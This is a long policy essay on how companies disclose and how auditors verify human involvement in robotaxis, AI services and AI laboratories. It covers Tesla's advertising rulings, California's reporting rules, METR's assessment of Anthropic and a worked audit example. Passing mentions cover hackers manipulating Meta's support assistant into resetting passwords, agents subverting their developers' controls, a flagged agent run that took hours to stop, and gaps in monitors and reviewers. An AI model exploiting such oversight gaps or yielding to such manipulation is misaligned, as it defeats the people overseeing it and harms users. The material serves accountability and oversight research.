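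Consumer law has similar limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, took action in 2024 against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. Under the final order, the company paid $193,000 and may not make such claims without evidence, but it doesn't have to publish how well the product performs.

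In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors, the FTC reasoned that buyers may have mistaken beliefs about an unlimited number of facts, so a seller's failure to correct one is not by itself deception. A court can compare a false statement with the truth, but a general duty to reveal everything relevant would have no clear limit. Lawmakers who want companies to disclose a particular figure therefore have to require it specifically.

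Bans on false claims may discourage companies from publishing figures. A robotaxi company that advertises one request for help every 300 miles could be sued if the true figure is one every 200 miles. A vague statement such as "our team is there when needed" is much harder to prove false.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Beginning in May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website for features that need a driver's constant attention, and wrote that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly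 approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech.

An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings that December but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

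Tesla avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's 17 February 2026 announcement, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. It also sued to overturn the ruling. Its lawyers wrote in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

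The case took years and led to a few changes in wording. Buyers can now see from the word "Supervised" that they must watch the road, which is a real improvement. But the DMV didn't require Tesla to disclose how often drivers have to take over, information that would presumably help buyers decide whether to pay for the feature.

On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed class actions against Tesla by Californian buyers, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware, Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported. That reasoning did not address whether the statement was true. It could also make class actions difficult against other companies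 that change their advertising often.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. In 2025 the government consulted on a list of reserved terms that included "self-driving" and "driverless", and it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

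If certain words were reserved for authorised vehicles, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that each term misleads. But the words still wouldn't reveal how often people intervene. Authorisation depends on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, so a company could use the same words for an authorised taxi that requests advice every 5 miles as for one that requests it every 5,000.

### What users have to be told

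Some laws make sellers explain a product's limits to the people who use it. Since 2023, for example, California has required dealers to give the buyer of a new car with partial automation a notice describing what the feature can and can't do. The notice covers the driver's job but doesn't include how often the average driver has to step in.

The EU's AI Act sets much broader duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply instructions covering its accuracy, its limitations and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Whoever supervises it must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely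 too much on a machine's recommendations.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Under that timetable, no provider has to comply yet. Cars come under separate EU approval rules, so the two articles don't directly cover robotaxis.

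Suppose an employer buys a service that ranks job applications. Under Article 13, the instructions might say that a recruiter should read every application the software marks for rejection. If the software can't read scanned documents, the seller may have its own staff type them in. The Act's oversight provisions are about the recruiter, who checks the system from outside. The typists help produce the ranking, so the instructions could describe the recruiter's role in detail without mentioning them.

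A lawyer could argue that a seller must declare its software's inability to read scans as a limitation. That argument seems right, and it might lead the seller to disclose its use of typists. But the seller could meet the requirement by writing that staff "may assist with some documents", and the employer still wouldn't know whether that meant 2% of applications or 60%.

Companies may disclose a little more under EU data protection law. A company must tell people who receives their personal data, or at least what kinds of recipients. If an outside firm types in the applications, the privacy notice should cover that firm. But a phrase such as "service providers" may be enough, and the notice doesn't have to include how many applications the firm handles.

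Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act does not require companies to tell customers when a person is doing work that the customers believe software is doing. Only the general law on deception covers that case.

### California's disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports are the best test so far of what happens when a government makes companies publish intervention figures. The state required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often the self-driving system had "disengaged". The first reports came out in January 2016.

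Under the old rules, a disengagement occurred when the car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Taking the wheel to park for lunch didn't count. Braking because a cyclist looked unsteady might have, depending on whether the car would have avoided the cyclist anyway, which each company had to judge for its own cars.

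Apple and Waymo counted disengagements very differently. In 2018 Apple reported 69,510 in about 80,000 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. Waymo reported 114 in about 1.27 million miles, or one every 11,000 miles. Apple's cars were probably worse, but at the start of the year Apple was also counting nearly every return to manual control. Google, whose project became Waymo, said in its first report that it replayed takeovers in a simulator to help judge what would have happened if the driver had not acted.

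In July 2018 Apple began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a broken traffic rule. It reported 28 in the next 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Before the change it had reported about three disengagements per mile. The software can't have become 6,000 times better in a month, so nearly all of the drop must have come from the new method of counting.

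Even the California DMV has described the old rule more broadly than its wording suggests. When it explained the 2026 changes, it wrote that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. Apple's early figures fit that description, while Waymo's fit the narrower wording, so differences between the two companies' figures partly reflect different interpretations of the rule.

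Companies had other objections. Kyle Vogt, then at Cruise, called it a myth in 2020 that disengagements showed whether a self-driving car was ready for commercial use. A company testing in central San Francisco would look worse than one testing the same software in a quiet suburb. A company could also improve its figure by choosing easy roads, or by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would be dangerous.

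### The case for keeping the reports

People who used the reports had good answers to some of these objections. Over about 424,000 miles, Google's technology had failed and handed control back to the driver 272 times, and drivers had intervened for safety another 69 times. In January 2016 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited these figures, Google's first, and asked how the company could propose a car without a steering wheel.

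That argument doesn't depend on comparing Google with anyone else. If Google's method left out some takeovers, the true number was higher than 341, which would have strengthened the argument. A count that misses some takeovers can therefore show that a system still needs people, but it can't show which of two systems needs them more.

The reports also gave reasons for disengagements. In 2018, Subho Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois analysed 5,328 disengagements from 12 companies. They attributed 64% to the machine-learning software, which had misjudged its surroundings or decided too late. Outsiders would have learned far less from crash reports alone, because the same companies reported only 42 accidents.

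Another defence is that readers can follow one company from year to year. This works only if the company keeps the same method, and Apple's 2018 change of method shows how misleading a trend can be when it doesn't. But Apple explained the change in its filing, so a careful reader could allow for it.

Most of the criticism is about the definition of a disengagement, which California has since tightened somewhat. The new rules replace disengagements with a narrower category, failures that stop the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* requires companies to report every time a test driver took over because of such a failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations". They can no longer leave out a takeover because a simulator predicted that nothing bad would have happened.

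The new count probably measures faults better than the old one, but it is less useful for measuring human work. If a test driver takes over 50 times in a week as a precaution and once because a sensor fails, the company reports one event, even though the driver was in the car all week and took over 51 times.

A more basic limitation of the old reports was that they covered only testing. A company didn't have to file them for a commercial service run under a deployment permit. California published much more about human help when employees sat behind the wheel than it did once the helpers had moved to an operations centre.

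### Remote staff under the new Californian rules

Under the 2026 rules, a company that wants to test without a driver in the car must describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum network delays. It must also explain how it decides how many assistants need to be available. Emergency services must be able to reach someone who knows the car's situation within 30 seconds.

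Remote drivers face stricter requirements than remote assistants. A remote driver must have held a valid licence for the past three years, with at most one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. An assistant needs training, certification for each kind of request, and a valid driving licence. The section on assistants doesn't require an American licence, although the company has to record where the licence was issued.

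Companies must also file several monthly reports from their test fleets. The table shows what each can reveal about human help.

| Report | What triggers an entry | What it shows about human help |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because of a failure | Takeovers by someone in the car, but not precautionary ones |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in traffic and a person has to drive it away | Whether remote assistance was tried first, how long the car was stopped, and who or what moved it |
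| Hard braking | The automated system brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Nothing |
| Miles travelled | Any driving in autonomous mode | Nothing by itself, but it turns the other counts into rates |

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without drivers in a month. Its assistants answer 20,000 requests, and ten cars get so badly stuck that someone has to drive them away. The DMV would receive ten immobilisation reports, from which it could calculate a rate of one per 100,000 miles. The reports wouldn't show that the cars received help every 50 miles on average.

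Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules for both testing and commercial service, also mentions no duty to report how often remote staff help. The DMV could probably estimate the rate from what it learns about staffing. It could probably also ask about the rate after an incident, because the rules let it demand more information about incidents on public roads.

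Companies have filed very few of the new reports, because the reporting began only 120 days after the rules took effect. The rules may also change again. According to Covington, the Teamsters union has vowed to sue over them, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

### Crash reports and Markey's bill

Since 2021, a federal standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA amended the order for the third time in June 2025, and Covington described it as still applying in May 2026. California requires companies to send it the same reports, and its rules keep the June 2025 requirements in place there even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

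A crash report can show that a remote worker was involved in a crash, but not how often remote workers help when nothing goes wrong. Crash reports also leave out serious mistakes that don't cause a crash. When a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin because of a remote assistant's wrong answer, it hit nobody, so there was no crash to report.

Senator Markey wants a law aimed directly at remote assistance. When he published his findings in March 2026, he said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for where assistants work, what qualifications they need and how much network delay is acceptable, along with "robust reporting requirements". He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. His office did not say whether companies would have to report how often their staff help, or whether the public would see the figures. No text of the bill appears to have been released by early December.

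Markey would have to solve the problem that made disengagements hard to compare. Waymo's cars send many requests that they resolve before anyone answers. Counting every request would make Waymo look more dependent on people than it is, while counting only the answers that changed the car's plan would leave out the work of an assistant who spent a minute confirming that the plan was safe. A bill could require companies to report both numbers and the staff time spent, and could define each measure.

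### AI laboratories and automation levels

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law written specifically for developers of the most powerful AI models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

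The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from AI they use internally, which is where laboratories do most of their delegation of research to agents. But it exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't request them. A developer could also assess the risk without disclosing how much of its research agents lead or how much of the agents' work people review.

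Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law, SB 53, for not addressing automation bias or fatigue among the people who supervise AI. Developers decide whether their frameworks promise human review of every major training decision, but the law binds them to any promises they make there.

In November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring developers to report how much of their research is done by AI, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. If lawmakers agree, this would be the first legal duty of its kind, and it would apply to companies that have so far published nothing comparable.

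The recommendation is part of a package that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists the package's main proposals, including state safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. To enforce that cap, the state would need to know how much people still contribute, which gives it a practical reason to collect data on automation levels.

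None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

Bills in Congress, none of which Congress has passed, would give the federal government more power over AI laboratories but contain little about delegation. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

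Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws "largely stop short" of requiring specific information about how much research companies hand over to AI. They suggest that a federal standards body design a reporting format, which companies could use in the documents that state laws already require. Companies would report automation levels, the decisions they reserve for people, and how much computing power agents can use without approval. They could give this information to a government in confidence, which would address much of their concern about competitors.

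Automation levels would be even easier to count inconsistently than disengagements. Suppose an agent designs and runs an experiment, and an engineer answers two of its questions. One laboratory might call this AL4 because the agent did most of the work, while another might call it AL3 because a person gave directions. If half of each laboratory's tasks were like this one, the first could report a share of AI-led research 50 percentage points higher than the second's, even though they work in the same way. Lawmakers could make the figures more comparable by publishing a few dozen worked examples with the correct level for each, and by requiring any laboratory that changes how it assigns levels to recalculate the previous year's figures.

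## How outsiders could check the claims

The company holds the logs, decides which events go into them and often chooses the definition of an intervention. Even if a law defines the term precisely, the company still does the counting. An audit is a check by someone outside the company who can see evidence the public can't. The auditor needs something to compare the company's count with, preferably records made for another purpose.

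### Evidence and the ways around it

System logs can show what the software did for each order, trip or session, but only include events that someone programmed the system to record. Presto got its "non-intervention" rate above 95% by counting only interventions by restaurant staff, which required no false entries. A company could also edit its logs before an audit. To detect this, an auditor can collect a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file, but this can't reveal events that were never logged.

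Payroll records are harder to falsify because employees and tax authorities would notice. A company can still hide helpers by calling them "quality analysts" or hiring them through a contractor. If it uses a contractor, the contractor's invoices are better evidence, since the contractor has to record every hour it wants to be paid for, including work its client would rather leave out. But an invoice for "operations support" reveals little, and the company could pay it through a subsidiary. The auditor should ask for records of all payments to outsourcing firms and the timesheets behind them.

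Someone with no access to the company can time its responses. A checkout that takes 10 seconds at night and 10 minutes at lunchtime may rely on a person, though overloaded software slows down too. Nate's alleged VIP list would have defeated this test. Outsiders can also measure network traffic. A car streaming several cameras to an operations centre sends far more data than one reporting only its position, even if the video is encrypted. However, the car may send video that nobody watches, and a company could hide when people are watching by streaming all the time.

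An auditor who visits a site unannounced can count the occupied desks and look at the screens. A manager who has a week's notice can send half the shift home before the auditor arrives. A visit also helps little if the assistants work from home, or for a contractor the auditor doesn't know about.

Workers can describe tasks that no log covers. But they may fear breaking a confidentiality agreement, and many see only one part of the operation. Former employees may also have a grievance, or a reputation to protect, as Builder.ai's engineers did. It helps to interview several people separately and ask for details the auditor can check, such as how many orders each person completes in a shift.

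Incident records can be very detailed. For example, federal investigators published a person's one-word answer that led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin. But incident records, like crash reports, can't show how often people help on an ordinary day. A company may also leave an event out of its own incident records by classifying it as routine.

A company could get around any one of these checks, but making the logs, timesheets and rosters match is much harder, especially when a contractor keeps some of them.

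### An audit of a 95% claim

Suppose a company takes telephone orders for restaurants and advertises that its AI handles 95% of them automatically. Last month it took 100,000 orders. An auditor would first define an automated order as one that no employee or contractor acted on before it reached the kitchen.

The auditor draws 1,000 orders at random from the restaurants' till records, because the company's own list might leave some out. She also chooses a month that has already ended, so the company can't change its staffing for the audit.

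The company's system log lists 50 of the 1,000 orders as handed to a worker, which matches the advertised 5%. The auditor then looks up the same orders in the workers' log, which the contractor keeps, and finds those 50 plus another 100 in which a worker corrected an item while the software continued the call. People therefore acted on at least 150 orders, or 15%. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

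Next she compares the work with the paid hours. A worker needs two minutes for a handed-over order and 30 seconds for a correction, so the month's 5,000 handovers and 10,000 corrections come to 250 hours. The workers' log shows that they are busy for half of each shift, so this work should need about 500 paid hours. The contractor billed 1,500. Subtracting the 500 hours and another 200 for training leaves 800 that she can't explain from either log.

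Eight hundred hours is about five full-time jobs, and the contractor's roster lists five people as "quality assurance". When the auditor visits, she finds them reading orders on a screen and releasing them to the kitchen. They use a separate program, and the company hadn't mentioned its log. That log contains 400 more of her 1,000 orders. In total, people acted on 550 of the orders, so the service is 45% automated.

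| Evidence used | Orders people acted on, per 1,000 | Human work per month | Paid hours this should need |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log | 50 | 167 hours | 333 |
| System log and workers' log | 150 | 250 hours | 500 |
| Both of these and the release log | 550 | 650 hours | 1,300 |

The last row matches the 1,300 hours that the contractor billed for work other than training. Its total is based on an assumed 36 seconds to release each order, which the auditor can time during her visit.

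The company could reply that its claim was true because the software handed over only 5% of orders. It could add that the quality staff changed just 20 of the 400 orders they released. The auditor should report that figure too, since it means that people completed or changed 170 of every 1,000 orders and only approved another 380. But those 380 still could not reach the kitchen until a person approved them.

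Paid hours alone don't prove an undercount, because the company might have said that its workers spend most of their shifts waiting. If so, 250 hours of work spread over 1,300 paid hours would keep them busy for less than 12 minutes an hour, which the auditor could check by watching a shift.

Outsiders can use the same arithmetic to catch a company that exaggerates how much people check. If the contractor had billed only 80 hours for the quality staff, and they were busy half the time, the month's 40,000 released orders would have received an average of 3.6 seconds of attention each. Nobody could have read the orders properly in that time, but the release log would look the same.

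### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unlike the imaginary auditor, who got every log she asked for, an evaluator invited in by a company has to accept the company's conditions, as METR did when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave METR free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the access went beyond what METR had expected and included benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did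 not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On a score that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

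METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. The estimate doesn't show how much of the research people still do, because a laboratory could double its speed while people direct every experiment.

The assessment also shows why worker testimony needs checking against other records. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The staff may have been right about their own tasks even if research overall sped up less, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

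Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason for secrecy than a robotaxi company has for withholding a yearly average, because details of how a laboratory speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

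Pistillo and colleagues write that METR was going to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic itself has proposed measuring three things, one of which is how a laboratory divides its computing power.

The public still learned a more precise figure from the assessment. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

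In May, METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. METR's published disagreements show that those ties haven't kept it from criticising Anthropic. But the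 objection about authority holds, since METR could not publish its best evidence.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis of redacted data, but readers still relied on METR's conclusion. Four days after METR published it, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that it had led many people to expect faster progress.

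Voluntary audits are also least likely to happen at the companies that most need them, because a company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to invite auditors.

### Certificates for AI agents

Feng and colleagues, whose five autonomy levels describe the role of an agent's user, propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and operating environment. To apply, the developer would have to submit evidence of how the agent behaves. Feng and colleagues also suggest testing for the least help an agent needs from a user to reach a required score.

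If a third party certified an agent's level of autonomy, buyers could rely on that instead of the seller's claim. But a certificate sets a maximum level and doesn't show how customers use the agent. Developers also change models and tools often, and each important change could require a new test.

The scale leaves out the seller's own staff, so the certifier would have to make sure they weren't helping during the test. It could choose when to run the test and have the seller's operations staff log out first. It would also need to be independent, because a certifier chosen and paid by developers has a reason to be lenient.

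### Planted errors

Pistillo and colleagues propose a reporting standard for AI laboratories that includes tests of whether people catch mistakes. In one test, the tester plants known flaws in the work of AI agents and counts how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. In another, the tester submits flawed proposals for major decisions and counts how many the responsible people reject.

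Other industries already test their workers with planted cases. The American airport security agency projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know. AI companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who handle what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested users, not these reviewers.

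The proposed measure needs a more careful definition. Suppose a tester plants 100 flaws, the monitors flag 90, and reviewers dismiss 30 of those as false alarms. The reviewers never see the ten that the monitors missed. A laboratory could report a miss rate of 10% by counting only the ten flaws that got past both the monitors and the reviewers, even though 40 flaws remain in the work. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

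They also want laboratories to report how long it takes to stop a problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. If a laboratory reported only the three minutes, its supervision would seem excellent. Delays could also grow quickly in an emergency. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, though reviewers could presumably work faster then.

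Apollo Research, which published the proposal, has tested monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Organisations like it would get more work if governments required outside checks, so policymakers should also consult people with less to gain.

### Metrics for governments and auditors

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. Some concern human work directly, such as how researchers divide their time and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Others are indirect, including the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

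Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some figures from companies in confidence, including those on high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts its developer's controls, and how companies use their computing power. Other figures might go only to auditors, to protect trade secrets or employees' privacy. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources.

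The indirect metrics are easy to misread. A laboratory that spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on salaries has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles its spending on computing to train a larger model, the share rises to about 95%, even if people do the same work as before. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric is reliable and recommend reading them together. For example, they would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people were also finding more defects in its work.

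They also suggest that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. That works well only when many companies report. If only two laboratories do, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. An average would also hide the fact that a single laboratory had stopped checking its agents.

Of the 14, researchers' time is probably the most useful for measuring human involvement. An auditor could compare it with paid hours, as in the ordering service, and see how many hours researchers spent reviewing agents' work. Time sheets are unpopular, though, and people fill them in carelessly. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations develop time-tracking software.

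### What records of 1,901 incidents leave out

Public databases of AI incidents may be an easier way to learn when people are supervising a system. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three of these databases and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved told investors in SEC filings before and after the incidents. In half of the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk.

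The study can't show how often a person was in a position to prevent the harm, because it didn't record this. It labelled each incident by the type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose, and which organisation provided or used the system. It placed 472 incidents under "human interaction", but that category concerns people's dealings with an AI system, so it doesn't show whether an employee was supervising the system.

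In one example, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to reset passwords. The labels cover the hackers' conversation with the assistant and the harm to account holders, but not whether a Meta employee had to approve a reset or could have stopped one.

Researchers could add a label to incident records showing whether a person approved the action, was watching, or was absent, with a fourth option for unclear records. Labeling 200 randomly chosen incidents would be enough to estimate each option's share to within about seven percentage points. The fourth option would probably be the most common, because the databases depend on media coverage and reporters rarely see a company's logs. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

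The filings also show how little companies may add when they can choose the wording. In 845 cases, the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of those cases, the company left the relevant passage unchanged in its next filing, and in another 44% it changed the passage but added nothing about that risk. If a rule only required companies to discuss human involvement, they might repeat vague sentences like "our staff may assist" for years.

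### Publishing, reporting in confidence or certifying

| | Public disclosure | Confidential reporting | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low if the company already counts, higher if someone audits the count | The same counting, plus government staff who can interpret it | Highest, because each product needs testing and retesting |
| Secrecy | Rivals see whatever the company publishes | Details stay with the government, unless they leak | Most evidence stays with the certifier |
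| What the public learns | The figure, though not whether it is right | Nothing, or an industry total | That a product passed, or its maximum level |

There is some evidence that publication changes how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But unlike a drop in injuries, a drop in request rates isn't necessarily good, because public pressure to lower them could make cars less careful.

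Confidential reporting avoids much of that pressure, but the public would have to trust the regulator to notice a problem and act on it. Certification is the easiest option for buyers to use, but it suits products that stay the same for years better than software that changes every month.

For robotaxis and services like the ordering company's, the options work better together. A company could give a regulator its detailed records in confidence, let an auditor check a sample against paid hours, and publish a yearly average after a delay. At five minutes an order, checking 1,000 orders takes about 83 hours. That is little work for a service with 100,000 orders a month, but a burden for a start-up with 500.

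AI laboratories have a better case for keeping evidence private, so the public will depend more on the auditor's judgement. The auditor should therefore be free to publish which checks it asked for and didn't get, and whether the company redacted evidence that the auditor's conclusions depend on. METR had the right to disclose such redactions at Anthropic, and without it readers might not have known how much evidence was missing.
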